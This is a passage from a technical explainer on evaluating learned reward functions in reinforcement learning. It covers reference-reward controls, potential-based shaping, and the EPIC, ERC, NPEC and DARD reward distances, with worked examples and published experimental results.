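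Another check, which requires no further training, is to compare the trained policy's return under the learned reward with that of a policy known to do well by the reference reward, such as the expert that supplied the demonstrations. If the expert's return is higher, training has missed a better policy and there is room for more optimisation. The learned reward may still be wrong, because some bad policy might have an even higher return than the expert. If the trained policy's return is higher, the learned reward ranks the two in the wrong order and is at least partly at fault.

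A reward with a large distance and a high return can be harmless or dangerous. Wulfe and colleagues made a harmless one for Bouncing Balls. It equals the shaped reward on every physically possible transition and gives random noise on impossible ones, such as the agent jumping across the scene. EPIC also uses impossible transitions, since they might become possible in another environment, and it gave this reward a distance of 0.642 from the true one. The noise can't affect any policy in Bouncing Balls itself, and policies trained on this reward had an average return of 12.2, the highest in the experiment. DARD, which uses a model of the environment to avoid most impossible transitions, gave a distance of zero.

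The dust reward could be in the same cell, with a return of 8 out of 10. Training for longer would help to distinguish it from the noisy reward, because policies trained on the noisy reward should perform as well or better, while those trained on the dust reward should get worse.

### Training on the reference reward as a control

Rollout evaluation has a partial remedy of its own. The usual comparison policy, trained on the reference reward, works as a control if it has the same algorithm, starting policy, settings and budget. The difference between this control and the policy trained on the learned reward is

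J(control) − J(trained) = reward error + (optimisation error with the learned reward − optimisation error with the reference reward)

The best possible return cancels out, so the calculation doesn't require it. If the algorithm falls equally far short on both rewards, the last bracket is zero and the difference equals the reward error.

*CriticHack* includes such controls for its drawer task, where a robot must open the middle drawer. In simulation, the starting policy succeeded 17.2 per cent of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1 per cent of the time. Five training runs on Robometer, the learned reward, raised success by 10.2 percentage points on average and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Five control runs, rewarded by the simulator's record of task completion, raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. The control runs show that training on this task does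 not by itself make the robot open the wrong drawer much more often. Because everything except the reward was the same, the extra failures must come from Robometer, though in principle they could come from how it affects training as well as from which outcomes it scores highly.

A control also keeps the tester from blaming a good reward when the algorithm is too weak for the task. In the first worked case, the perfect reward produced a return of 3. A control trained on an identical reward would also earn about 3, so the tester would see no difference. But when a control fails this badly, the experiment gives little evidence about the quality of any learned reward.

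The dust reward can still pass. Suppose the control reaches a return of 8 in the same training time, so its optimisation error is 2. The dust run's optimisation error is −4, so the difference in return between the runs is 6 + (−4 − 2) = 0. The two policies have the same return even though the dust reward has a reward error of 6 and the control's reward has none.

The control also assumes that both rewards are about equally easy to train on, which the Bouncing Balls results contradict. Policies trained on the true reward had an average return of 9.61, while those trained on the shaped version averaged 12.0. With the true reward as the control and the shaped reward under test, the difference is 9.61 − 12.0, or about −2.4, although the reward error is zero. Policies trained on the preference-learned reward averaged 10.8, about 1.2 above the true-reward control and 1.2 below the shaped one. Running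 both controls is worthwhile because the gap between them shows how much the form of a reward can matter when its content is perfect. A learned reward that scores between them could be perfect or have a modest reward error.

Which reward looks better can also depend on when training stops. Razin and colleagues trained one language model on the reference reward and others on learned rewards. In the first couple of epochs, training on some of the learned rewards raised the reference score faster than training on the reference reward did. With longer training, those gains levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compared two learned rewards, a judge trained for the task and an off-the-shelf one. The trained judge's policy peaked at a gold rating of 803 but had fallen to 502 by step 460, when the off-the-shelf judge's policy was at its peak of 542.

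Comparing runs at several training lengths would catch such reversals, unless the tester reports only each run's highest score on the reference reward. For the trained judge, that would mean reporting 803 and omitting the fall to 502. One option tested in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* avoids this by keeping the version of the policy that scores highest on the reward it was trained on.

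A control does not show how far its own policy is from the best possible one. In *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) address this by constructing tasks whose optimal policy and return they know in advance and withhold from the learner. A tester could measure the control's optimisation error exactly on such a task, because the control has no reward error. The tester could also measure the regret of a policy trained on a learned reward, but would still have to find the best policy for that reward to split the regret into reward error and optimisation error.

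## Measuring distance while ignoring differences that do not matter

A distance between rewards should be small when the rewards lead to the same behaviour and large when they lead to different behaviour. The straight-line distance between two lists of rewards meets neither requirement. It can be large between rewards that rank all policies identically, as the cleaning robot's tenfold reward showed. It can also be small between rewards that rank policies in opposite orders, since, as Skalse and colleagues point out, a tiny reward and its negative lie close together. If the robot's rewards are divided by 1,000, tidying the study earns 0.004 and cleaning the kitchen earns 0.01, so the kitchen ranks above the study and the study above waiting. The negative of this reward gives −0.004 and −0.01 instead, which reverses the order and makes waiting in the hall forever the best policy. The distance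 between the two rewards is only about 0.02, and dividing by a larger number would make it smaller.

Dividing each reward by its length before measuring distance fixes both problems. A reward's length is its straight-line distance from a reward of zero everywhere. After this division, the tenfold reward is identical to the reference, and the tiny reward and its negative are 2 apart, the maximum distance between two rewards of length 1. But this corrects only for scale, and rewards can also differ harmlessly by potential shaping.

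### Why potential shaping is harmless

To shape a reward, one gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. Each transition then earns an extra amount, the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the robot's hall has a potential of 9, the kitchen 10, and a finished run 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards become:

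| | Reference reward | Shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the hall | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Tidy the study | 4 | 0 − 9 = −9 | −5 |
| Go to the kitchen | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| Clean the kitchen | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

Both rewards give the same ranking of policies and the same gaps between them, because every policy's return has dropped by exactly 9, the potential of the hall. The return of the kitchen policy has gone from 9 to 0, that of the study policy from 4 to −5, and that of waiting forever from 0 to −9. Yet the straight-line distance between the two rewards is 13.5, while a reward of zero everywhere is only 10.8 from the reference.

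This works for any potential because the shaping terms cancel along a trajectory. Each state's potential comes in when the agent arrives and goes out again when it leaves. Over a run from s₀ to s_T, the discounted shaping adds up to

[γ Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ [γ Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the first term on the right approaches zero as the run continues, if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The second term depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not choose. The argument does not depend on the dynamics, so the result holds in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor.

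The theorem comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). Lecture slides on that paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), prove it one decision at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the best return the agent can get after taking action a in state s. By the Bellman equation, Q(s, a) is the expected value of the immediate reward plus γ times the best Q available in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the expectation, gives the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q(s, a). Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it doesn't change which action is best.

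The same identity holds for any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal after shaping. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more broadly that shaping preserves the ordering of all policies, since it shifts all their values equally.

Bonuses that do not come from a potential can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point. In Klassen's small version, each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. One move forward and one move back now give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, and without discounting the cyclist can collect this forever. If the bonus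 instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 at each position towards the goal, moving back subtracts the 3 again, and the round trip gives −2, as it did without the bonus.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, when there is discounting, it is too strong to explain this by saying that shaping adds nothing over a loop, as people sometimes do. If the robot's hall had a potential of −2, waiting there would earn 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 at every step, for a discounted total of 2 over an endless wait. This looks like the harmful waiting reward from earlier, but it gives the robot no reason to wait because every other policy that starts in the hall also gains 2.

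*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that when a run ends, its final state must have a potential of zero, because no later transition subtracts that potential. If the state after tidying the study in the table above had a potential of 10, tidying the study would earn 4 + 9 − 9 = 4. The kitchen policy would still have a return of 0, so the robot would choose the study.

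### Which differences to ignore

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that apart from positive scaling, potential shaping is the only change to a reward guaranteed to preserve optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment. Gleave and colleagues explain that for any other added term, there is some combination of reward and dynamics for which the old and new rewards share no optimal policy.

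Together, the two results say exactly which differences a distance should ignore if it has to work for unknown dynamics. Gleave and colleagues call two rewards equivalent when one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential shaping:

R₂(s, a, s′) = λ R₁(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with λ > 0

The definition also covers adding a constant c to every reward, since this is the same as shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. In an endless run, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return. In a task that ends, it can change which policy is best, because the finished run would have a non-zero potential. If the cleaning robot earned an extra 2 on every step, waiting forever would be worth 20, and the kitchen only 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8. Gleave and colleagues assume endless runs, so to apply their distance to a task that ends, a tester should treat the finished run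 as a state in which the agent stays and earns nothing, and include that state in the comparison. Otherwise the distance will miss an error like the extra 2.

### EPIC's first step: removing the shaping

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) first rewrites each reward in a standard form, the canonical reward, so that any two rewards that differ only by shaping become identical. It then compares the canonical rewards in a way that ignores scale.

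The canonical reward for a transition from s to s′ is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ R(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are two states drawn independently from the same distribution, A is an action drawn from another distribution, and E denotes the average over these draws. So E[R(s, A, S′)] is the average reward for taking a random action in state s and landing in a random state. The formula doesn't use the environment's dynamics, so the average includes impossible transitions.

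If someone shapes the reward with a potential Φ, all four terms change. Writing m for the average potential of a randomly drawn state, the changes are:

| Term | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γ R(s′, A, S′), averaged | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
| −R(s, A, S′), averaged | Φ(s) − γm |
| −γ R(S, A, S′), averaged | γm − γ²m |
| Total | 0 |

The second term removes the potential of the next state, and the third removes the potential of the current state. Both leave behind some average potential, which the fourth term cancels. This cancellation requires S and S′ to have the same average potential, so EPIC draws them from the same distribution. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that γ times the difference between the two averages would otherwise remain.

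Canonicalisation is itself a form of potential shaping. In effect, it uses the average reward for leaving a state as the state's potential. The canonical reward therefore has the same best policies as the original.

One drawback of EPIC's averaging is that an error in the reward of one transition affects the adjustments to others. Gleave and colleagues calculate the size of this effect. With three equally likely states, one action and a discount factor of 0.9, changing one transition's reward by 3 changes the adjustment to other transitions by up to 1.3. With 1,000 equally likely states, the maximum is about 0.003. They therefore recommend drawing states and actions from broad distributions.

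### EPIC's second step: removing the scale

The second step compares the two canonical rewards over many transitions, drawn from the coverage distribution. The comparison uses the Pearson correlation ρ, which measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. It is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, 0 when there is no linear relationship, and −1 when one list is a negative multiple of the other plus a constant. The Pearson distance turns this into a number from 0 to 1:

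D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, and −1 gives a distance of 1. Uncorrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart, which explains the baseline of roughly 0.7 for unrelated rewards. Small distances require very high correlations. For example, a distance of 0.1 requires a correlation of 0.98.

The Pearson distance D is half the straight-line distance between the two lists of rewards after each list has its mean subtracted and is divided by its spread. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC is therefore half the distance between the two canonical rewards after each is divided by its length, with common transitions counting for more. This holds only if the coverage distribution draws states and actions in the same way as the canonicalisation step, because otherwise the canonical rewards need not average zero. Transitions recorded from a policy will rarely meet this condition,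 since each next state depends on the current one. Gleave and colleagues allow the distributions to differ, but Skalse and colleagues note that this breaks some of EPIC's theoretical results.

### Why a pseudometric

In mathematics, a metric is a distance that is zero only between identical objects. That is too strict here, because the robot's reference reward and its shaped version are different functions that should have a distance of zero. A pseudometric allows this but keeps the other rules: the distance from a reward to itself is zero, the distance between two rewards is the same in either direction, and going from one reward to another through a third is never shorter than going directly (the triangle inequality).

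The triangle inequality is useful when the reference reward takes a lot of resources to evaluate. Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a less demanding proxy to it once and comparing all the learned rewards with the proxy. If the proxy is within 0.05 of the reference and a learned reward is 0.10 from the proxy, then the learned reward is between 0.05 and 0.15 from the reference.

This is also why the formula has a square root. Suppose one reward has a correlation of 0.5 with each of two others, and those two have a correlation of −0.5 with each other. Without the square root, the distances would be 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, so the distance between the last two rewards would be greater than the sum of their distances to the first. With the square root, the distances are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.87, so it is smaller than the sum.

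### A worked example

In the earlier example, a user preferred state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranked them A, C, B. Suppose the reference reward for reaching A, B and C is 2, 1 and 0, and the learned reward is 2, 0 and 1. Suppose also that the agent can move from any state to any state, and that the coverage distribution weights all nine transitions equally.

The reward here depends only on the state reached, so the average reward for leaving a state is the same for every state. It equals r, the average reward over all destinations. The three averages in the formula then come to γr − r − γr = −r, so the canonical reward is the original reward minus a constant. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the correlation, so for rewards of this kind, EPIC is the Pearson distance between the rewards for the states reached.

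Both rewards have a mean of 1. Subtracting it leaves 1, 0 and −1 for the reference and 1, −1 and 0 for the learned reward. The products of the paired values add up to 1, and each list's squares add up to 2, so the correlation is 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5. The distance is therefore √((1 − 0.5)/2) = 0.5, even though the regret is zero.

If A is no longer available, the reference reward gives 1 for B and 0 for C, and the learned reward gives 0 for B and 1 for C. The correlation is −1, so the distance is 1, the maximum. The rewards' agreement about A had hidden their complete disagreement about everything else. The distance therefore depends heavily on which transitions are compared.

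To see what canonicalisation contributes, we can shape the reference reward with a potential of 10 on A and 0 on B and C, again with a discount factor of 0.9. This adds 9 to the reward for moving into A from B or C, subtracts 10 from the reward for leaving A, and subtracts 1 from the reward for staying in A.

| Transition | Reference reward | Shaped reference | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
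| A to A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A to B | 1 | −9 | 0 |
| A to C | 0 | −10 | −1 |
| B or C to A | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| B or C to B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B or C to C | 0 | 0 | −1 |

For example, the move from A to B has a shaped reward of −9. The average shaped reward is 4 for leaving B, −6 for leaving A, and 2/3 overall. The canonical reward is therefore −9 + 0.9 × 4 + 6 − 0.9 × 2/3 = 0, the same as for the unshaped reference.

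Without canonicalisation, the correlation between the reference and its shaped version is 0.66, which gives a Pearson distance of about 0.41. That is nearly as large as the distance of 0.5 between the reference and the learned reward with the wrong ranking. If a benchmark supplied its reference in the shaped form, the raw distances would be 0.41 for a perfect learned reward and 0.45 for the one with the wrong ranking, whereas EPIC would give 0 and 0.5.

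### Estimating EPIC from samples

With three states, one can calculate every average exactly. For larger problems, Gleave and colleagues estimate EPIC from a batch of transitions from the coverage distribution and a batch of state-action pairs. For each transition, they compute the average reward for leaving s′ and the average for leaving s, using the actions in the second batch and treating its states as destinations. They then calculate the Pearson distance over the transitions. They leave out the last term of the canonicalisation formula because it is the same for every transition and so does not affect the correlation.

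The standard batches hold 32,768 samples each, so each reward function needs about a billion evaluations. The quick version uses batches of 4,096 and needs about 17 million. A small second batch still removes shaping completely because both averages use the same actions and destinations. The potentials of s and s′ therefore cancel whatever the batch contains, leaving only a constant. Sampling errors mainly affect the estimated distance between rewards that really differ.

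The estimate requires the reward's value on invented transitions, such as a jump from one end of a maze to the other. A tester can compute these values if the reward is a formula or a neural network, but sometimes has only a log of transitions and their rewards. Nyanhongo and colleagues simulated this case with eight states, one action and a discount factor of 0.5. Each reward was 1 plus random potential shaping, so the canonical reward should always have been 0. Across 1,000 simulations, the estimate for one transition was always 0 when the log was complete. Its standard deviation was 2.84 when about a third of the transitions were missing and 7.36 when 77 per cent were missing. The formula divides each sum of rewards by the full number of samples, so missing transitions make the averages wrong and the shaping no longer cancels.

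### Two simpler distances

Gleave and colleagues had no established method to compare EPIC with, so they devised two of their own.

Episode return correlation (ERC) is the Pearson distance between a set of trajectories' returns under one reward and their returns under the other. It is easy to compute, and it ignores shaping in endless discounted runs that all start in the same state, because shaping then changes every return by the same amount. When runs can start in different states, ERC no longer ignores shaping. If half the cleaning robot's runs start in the hall and half in a bedroom, shaping both rewards with a potential of 1,000 on the hall lowers the return of every run that starts there by 1,000. The returns then depend mostly on where each run began, so the distance falls almost to 0, however different the two rewards are. Using −1,000 for one of the rewards instead pushes the distance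 almost to 1. Neither change affects which policies are best.

Nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC) takes all the rewards equivalent to the first reward, finds the one closest to the second, and measures the straight-line distance between those two. This distance grows with the scale of the second reward, so NPEC divides it by the distance it would get if the first reward were zero. Searching over equivalents of both rewards would not work, because shrinking both towards zero would make any two rewards look identical.

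NPEC ignores shaping and scale, but the distance can depend on the order of the two rewards. Gleave and colleagues prove this with an undiscounted example that has two states, in which the agent can only stay where it is. One reward gives 0 and 2 in the two states, and the other gives 1 in both. Shaping has no effect here, so only the scale can change. Halving the first reward turns it into 0 and 1, which is half as far from the second reward as a reward of zero is. Scaling the second reward brings it no closer to the first than a reward of zero, because any decrease in the gap in one state is offset by an increase in the other. The distance is therefore 0.5 in one direction and 1 in the other, so NPEC is not symmetric and cannot be a pseudometric.

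A more practical problem is that the search for the best potential can fail. Except in very small environments, Gleave and colleagues had to search by training a neural network, so NPEC brings back a form of the optimisation error that direct comparison was supposed to avoid. For two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, NPEC estimates often exceeded 1, which is impossible for the true value.

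### Results on PointMass

Gleave and colleagues tested the three distances on hand-written rewards, where they knew which pairs were equivalent. In PointMass, the goal is to move a point to the origin of a line by accelerating it left or right. The sparse reward is 1 within 0.05 of the origin and 0 elsewhere. The dense reward adds shaping based on the distance from the origin. Each comes in two versions, with and without a penalty for strong acceleration. A fifth reward is the negative of the distance from the origin.

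A sparse and a dense reward that treat acceleration the same way are equivalent, so the correct distance between them is 0. The first row of the table gives the estimates for such pairs, and for ERC and NPEC it shows the pair that Gleave and colleagues single out. The other rows cover all 25 comparisons among the five rewards.

| | EPIC | ERC | NPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between equivalent rewards | below 0.001 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
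| Average width of 95 per cent interval | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| Computing time | 1 hour 52 minutes | 23 minutes | 8 or 31 hours |

ERC and NPEC both give equivalent rewards a distance more than halfway up the scale, but for different reasons. ERC fails because PointMass starts each run at a random position. More data would not help, because ERC's intervals are already narrow and it is estimating the wrong quantity. NPEC would give 0 if its search succeeded, so its 0.58 is entirely search error.

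Gleave and colleagues report two running times for NPEC, 31 hours in their main text and just over eight hours in a detailed table. Either way, it was the slowest of the three methods. Even the 17-second version of EPIC had an average interval width of 0.009, much narrower than NPEC's.

ERC did better on HalfCheetah and Hopper, where all the rewards had similar shaping. On Hopper, it also detected a similarity that EPIC missed. The Hopper rewards included running and backflip rewards, each with a forward and a backward version. EPIC put every running reward about 0.71 from every backflip reward, as if they were unrelated, while ERC gave smaller distances when both rewards favoured the same direction. Gleave and colleagues consider ERC useful in some cases, partly because it is easy to implement, but advise against relying on it alone when the rewards may differ by shaping.

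## Choosing the transitions on which rewards are compared

A reward distance depends only on the transitions used to compute it. Direct comparison therefore produces its own false positives when a learned reward is wrong only on transitions the tester leaves out. It also produces false negatives when the tester includes impossible transitions on which a good learned reward has meaningless values.

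EPIC's false positives come from gaps in the coverage distribution, which usually consists of transitions recorded from some policy. Its false negatives come from the invented transitions that its canonicalisation step averages over.

### Errors in rarely visited places

Suppose a learned reward matches the reference except on one transition in 10,000, where it is too high by ten times the reference's standard deviation. Without canonicalisation, the correlation is about 0.995 and the distance is 0.05, which looks excellent. If the tester's policy visits the faulty transitions a hundred times as often, the distance rises to 0.38, even though the learned reward and its optimal policy haven't changed.

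Gleave and colleagues built their Mirage reward, which overvalues one spot behind the PointMaze wall, to exploit this. They measured the EPIC distance from the true reward to Mirage and to four learned rewards, using transitions from a policy that acts at random, an expert policy, and a mixture of the two.

| Reward | Random policy | Expert policy | Mixture | Return of new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
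| Learned from labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On the expert's transitions, the estimated distance from Mirage to the true reward is 0.00005. Sampling error alone produces the same estimate when the true reward is compared with itself, so Mirage is indistinguishable from the true reward on these transitions. The expert goes straight to the goal and has no reason to pass the spot.

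The mixture follows one of the two policies at a time, with a 5 per cent chance of switching at each step. The expert policy takes the agent round the wall and the random policy then takes it off the direct path, so the agent reaches the spot far more often. With this mixture, Mirage's distance is about the same as the state-only AIRL reward's.

A wide confidence interval can be a sign that a handful of samples determine the result. Under the random policy, the 95 per cent interval for Mirage runs from 0.003 to 0.035, a tenfold range, whereas the intervals for the learned rewards stay within 1 per cent of their means. But this only helps if the sample sometimes includes the faulty spot. On the expert's transitions, even the upper end of Mirage's interval is only 0.00009.

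For the four learned rewards, the choice among these three sources matters much less. Each EPIC distance changes by less than a factor of two, and the ranking stays the same. NPEC and ERC, the two simpler distances, are far more sensitive to the choice. On transitions from the random policy, the NPEC distance from the true reward is 96 times as large for the state-only AIRL reward as for the preference-learned one, but on transitions from the expert it is only twice as large. The same ratio falls from 22 to about 1.5 for ERC, and only from about 8 to 5 for EPIC.

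### Broad but plausible coverage

Gleave and colleagues recommend a coverage distribution that is broad but limited to plausible transitions. An expert's transitions are too narrow because they cover only a path from the start to the goal. Pairing states at random is too broad because most of the sampled transitions are jumps across the maze, so the agent's real moves have little effect on the distance.

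They also tried four deliberately poor distributions. The first draws the state, action and next state independently from the random policy's records. The second draws states from a bell curve unrelated to the maze. The third confines the random policy to a square 0.09 on each side, although the goal is 0.5 away. The fourth uses a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal.

| Reward | Shuffled | Bell curve | Small square | Wrong corner |
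|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from labels | 0.128 | 0.398 | 0.705 | 0.206 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.147 | 0.433 | 0.463 | 0.349 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.573 | 0.541 | 0.713 | 0.710 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.771 | 0.628 | 0.558 | 0.669 |
| Mirage | 0.042 | 0.00006 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 |

The paper's figures show that EPIC's ranking of the learned rewards changes under two of these distributions, although the text reports a change under only one. In the wrong corner, the two AIRL rewards swap places, which hardly matters because both are bad. The change in the small square is more serious. The reward learned from labels, which trains nearly expert policies, has a distance of 0.705 there, as if it were unrelated to the true reward. The AIRL reward that depends on state and action has a lower distance, 0.558, even though it trains terrible policies. The true reward probably varies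 so little within the square that small errors in the learned reward dominate the correlation.

Drawing transitions from the bell curve preserves the ranking but narrows the differences. The best and worst learned rewards are 0.398 and 0.628 from the true reward, compared with 0.036 and 0.776 when the transitions come from the random policy. None of the four distributions reveals the flaw in Mirage.

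The mixture did expose the fault, but Gleave and colleagues had put it in a place that the mixture happens to reach. A tester with an unfamiliar reward doesn't know where to look. The tester could add transitions from a policy trained on the learned reward. This requires training a policy again, though the policy only has to find the fault and does not have to be optimal. Gleave and colleagues point out that rollout evaluation has the same limitation, because any test that treats the reward as a black box can only give information about the transitions it visits.

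### Transitions that cannot happen

EPIC's averages include impossible transitions. A reward defined by a simple formula usually has sensible values for these transitions, but a neural network's training data doesn't determine what its values for them should be. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No similar transition appears in the data, so the learned reward for it is likely to be arbitrary. EPIC subtracts averages that include these arbitrary values from the rewards of real transitions, so the canonical rewards can disagree even where the original rewards match.

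### How DARD avoids most of them

Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which Wulfe and colleagues developed, keeps EPIC's correlation step but changes the averages. It requires a transition model, which takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. The transformed reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ R(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γ R(S′, A, S″)]

The formula looks almost the same as EPIC's, but S′ is a state that the model predicts after a random action in s, and S″ is one that it predicts after a random action in s′. In EPIC, both are random states from anywhere in the environment.

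The first term is the original reward. The second is the discounted average reward for leaving s′, and the third subtracts the average reward for leaving s, in both cases using only moves that the model considers possible. The fourth removes the shaping that the second and third leave behind. If someone shapes the reward with a potential Φ, the terms change as follows, with m′ and m″ as the average potentials of S′ and S″:

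| Term | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γ R(s′, A, S″), averaged | γ²m″ − γΦ(s′) |
| −R(s, A, S′), averaged | Φ(s) − γm′ |
| −γ R(S′, A, S″), averaged | γm′ − γ²m″ |
| Total | 0 |

The fourth term uses transitions from S′ to S″, but some of these are impossible because S″ follows from s′, not from S′. Suppose an agent on a line can move at most 1 unit per step, and the transition under comparison takes it from position 1 to position 2. Then S′ lies between 0 and 2, and S″ between 1 and 3, so the fourth term can include a jump from 0 to 3. EPIC would include jumps from one end of the line to the other. Replacing S″ in the fourth term with true successors of S′ would avoid the long jumps, but the shaping would no longer cancel.

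The cancellation works for any transition model, so even a very inaccurate one cannot make equivalent rewards look different. When the rewards are not equivalent, DARD may pick up irrelevant disagreements if the model predicts impossible moves, and may miss relevant ones if it leaves out possible moves. Wulfe and colleagues imagine a driving model that was trained on few collisions and never predicts one. Two rewards that differ only on collisions might then have a distance of zero, unless the coverage distribution itself contains collisions.

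### DARD and EPIC on learned rewards

Wulfe and colleagues compared EPIC and DARD in Bouncing Balls and Reacher. For DARD's transition model, they used the simulator itself in Reacher and, in Bouncing Balls, a simple rule that each ball keeps its current velocity apart from the agent's own acceleration. They learned one reward from preferences and another by regression on the shaped version of the true reward, so that the distances would have some shaping to remove. As a check, they trained a further regression reward on data that paired states with randomly chosen actions and next states, and so included the kind of impossible transitions that EPIC uses.

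The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward, measured on transitions from a random policy and from an expert. It also gives the true return of policies trained on each reward. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Learned reward | DARD, random | EPIC, random | DARD, expert | EPIC, expert | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bouncing Balls** | | | | | |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 0.013 | 0.613 | 12.0 |
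| Regression, shuffled data | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 11.9 |
| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 0.060 | 0.650 | 10.8 |
| **Reacher** | | | | | |
| Regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 0.184 | 0.175 | 82.3 |
| Regression, shuffled data | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.130 | 0.061 | 80.4 |
| Preferences | 0.064 | 0.165 | 0.251 | 0.170 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC gives the ordinary regression reward a distance of 0.690, close to the value for unrelated rewards, even though policies trained on that reward do as well as any in the experiment. DARD gives the same reward a distance of 0.028. The reward trained on shuffled data has a small distance by both measures, which confirms that impossible transitions are the cause. Training on shuffled data isn't a general remedy, because it requires labels for impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues had a formula for the true reward and could compute these labels,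 but a person can't easily say how good it is for a ball to jump across the scene.

The size of the effect in Bouncing Balls partly reflects the experiment's setup. The reward network's inputs were deliberately chosen to cause trouble. They included the squared distance between the balls' positions before and after a move, which is tiny for real moves and enormous for jumps. In Reacher, the network received the plain states and action, and EPIC's distance for the regression reward was smaller, at 0.182.

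The Reacher comparison is more worrying. Policies trained on the regression reward had an average return of 82.3, against 32.8 for the preference-learned reward, yet EPIC places the preference-learned reward nearer to the true reward. The two distances differ by only 0.017, with standard errors of 0.004 and 0.011, so the reversed order could be chance. It is safer to conclude that EPIC could not distinguish a good reward from a bad one here.

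DARD ranks the good and bad rewards correctly. The gap of 0.014 is several times its standard error, but small for such a large difference in return. The two regression rewards are further apart, at 0.031 and 0.050, although their policies perform about equally well. DARD's ranking of the good and bad rewards is therefore more informative here than the distances.

Many users have no simulator, so Wulfe and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict the next state. The resulting distances were nearly the same, except on the expert's transitions in Reacher, where the distance fell from 0.184 to 0.143 for the regression reward and from 0.251 to 0.210 for the preference-learned reward. These lower distances made both learned rewards look better than they were. The expert keeps the arm close to the target, where a tiny movement decides whether it earns the bonus for reaching the goal.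 The network tended to predict movements that were too large, which put the arm clearly outside the bonus area, where rewards are easier to learn.

### When neighbouring rewards are nearly equal

Apart from theoretical objections to its formula, DARD has the practical weakness that it can give a reward a larger distance than its quality warrants. In Wulfe and colleagues' PointMaze experiment, a regression reward had a distance of 0.195 by DARD and only 0.015 by EPIC on transitions from a random policy. On the expert's transitions, its DARD distance was 0.480. Policies trained on this reward did worse than those trained on the true reward, with an average return of −8.02 compared with −4.73, but one would expect a distance of 0.480 from a much worse reward.

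The cause is that DARD compares each transition with its neighbours. For a reward that depends only on the current state, such as the negative distance to a goal, the first and third terms of DARD's formula cancel, leaving γ times the difference between the reward at s′ and the average reward at the other states the agent could have reached. If each step is very short, these differences are tiny. EPIC compares the reward at s′ with the average over the whole maze, so the differences are much larger.

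Suppose the learned reward has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.3 across the maze, the distance computed over the whole maze is about 0.02. If the true reward's standard deviation among neighbouring states is only 0.01, the same as that of the errors, the distance computed over those states is about 0.38. Making each step five times longer would raise the standard deviation among neighbours to about 0.05 and lower the distance to 0.10.

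Wulfe and colleagues tested this by making PointMaze's steps five times longer. DARD's distance for the regression reward fell from 0.195 to 0.016 under the random policy and from 0.480 to 0.048 under the expert policy. They had already added a bonus for reaching the target and lengthened the steps in Reacher for the same reason, so the Reacher results do not show how DARD would perform on the original task. They advise using DARD only where at least some neighbouring transitions have clearly different rewards.

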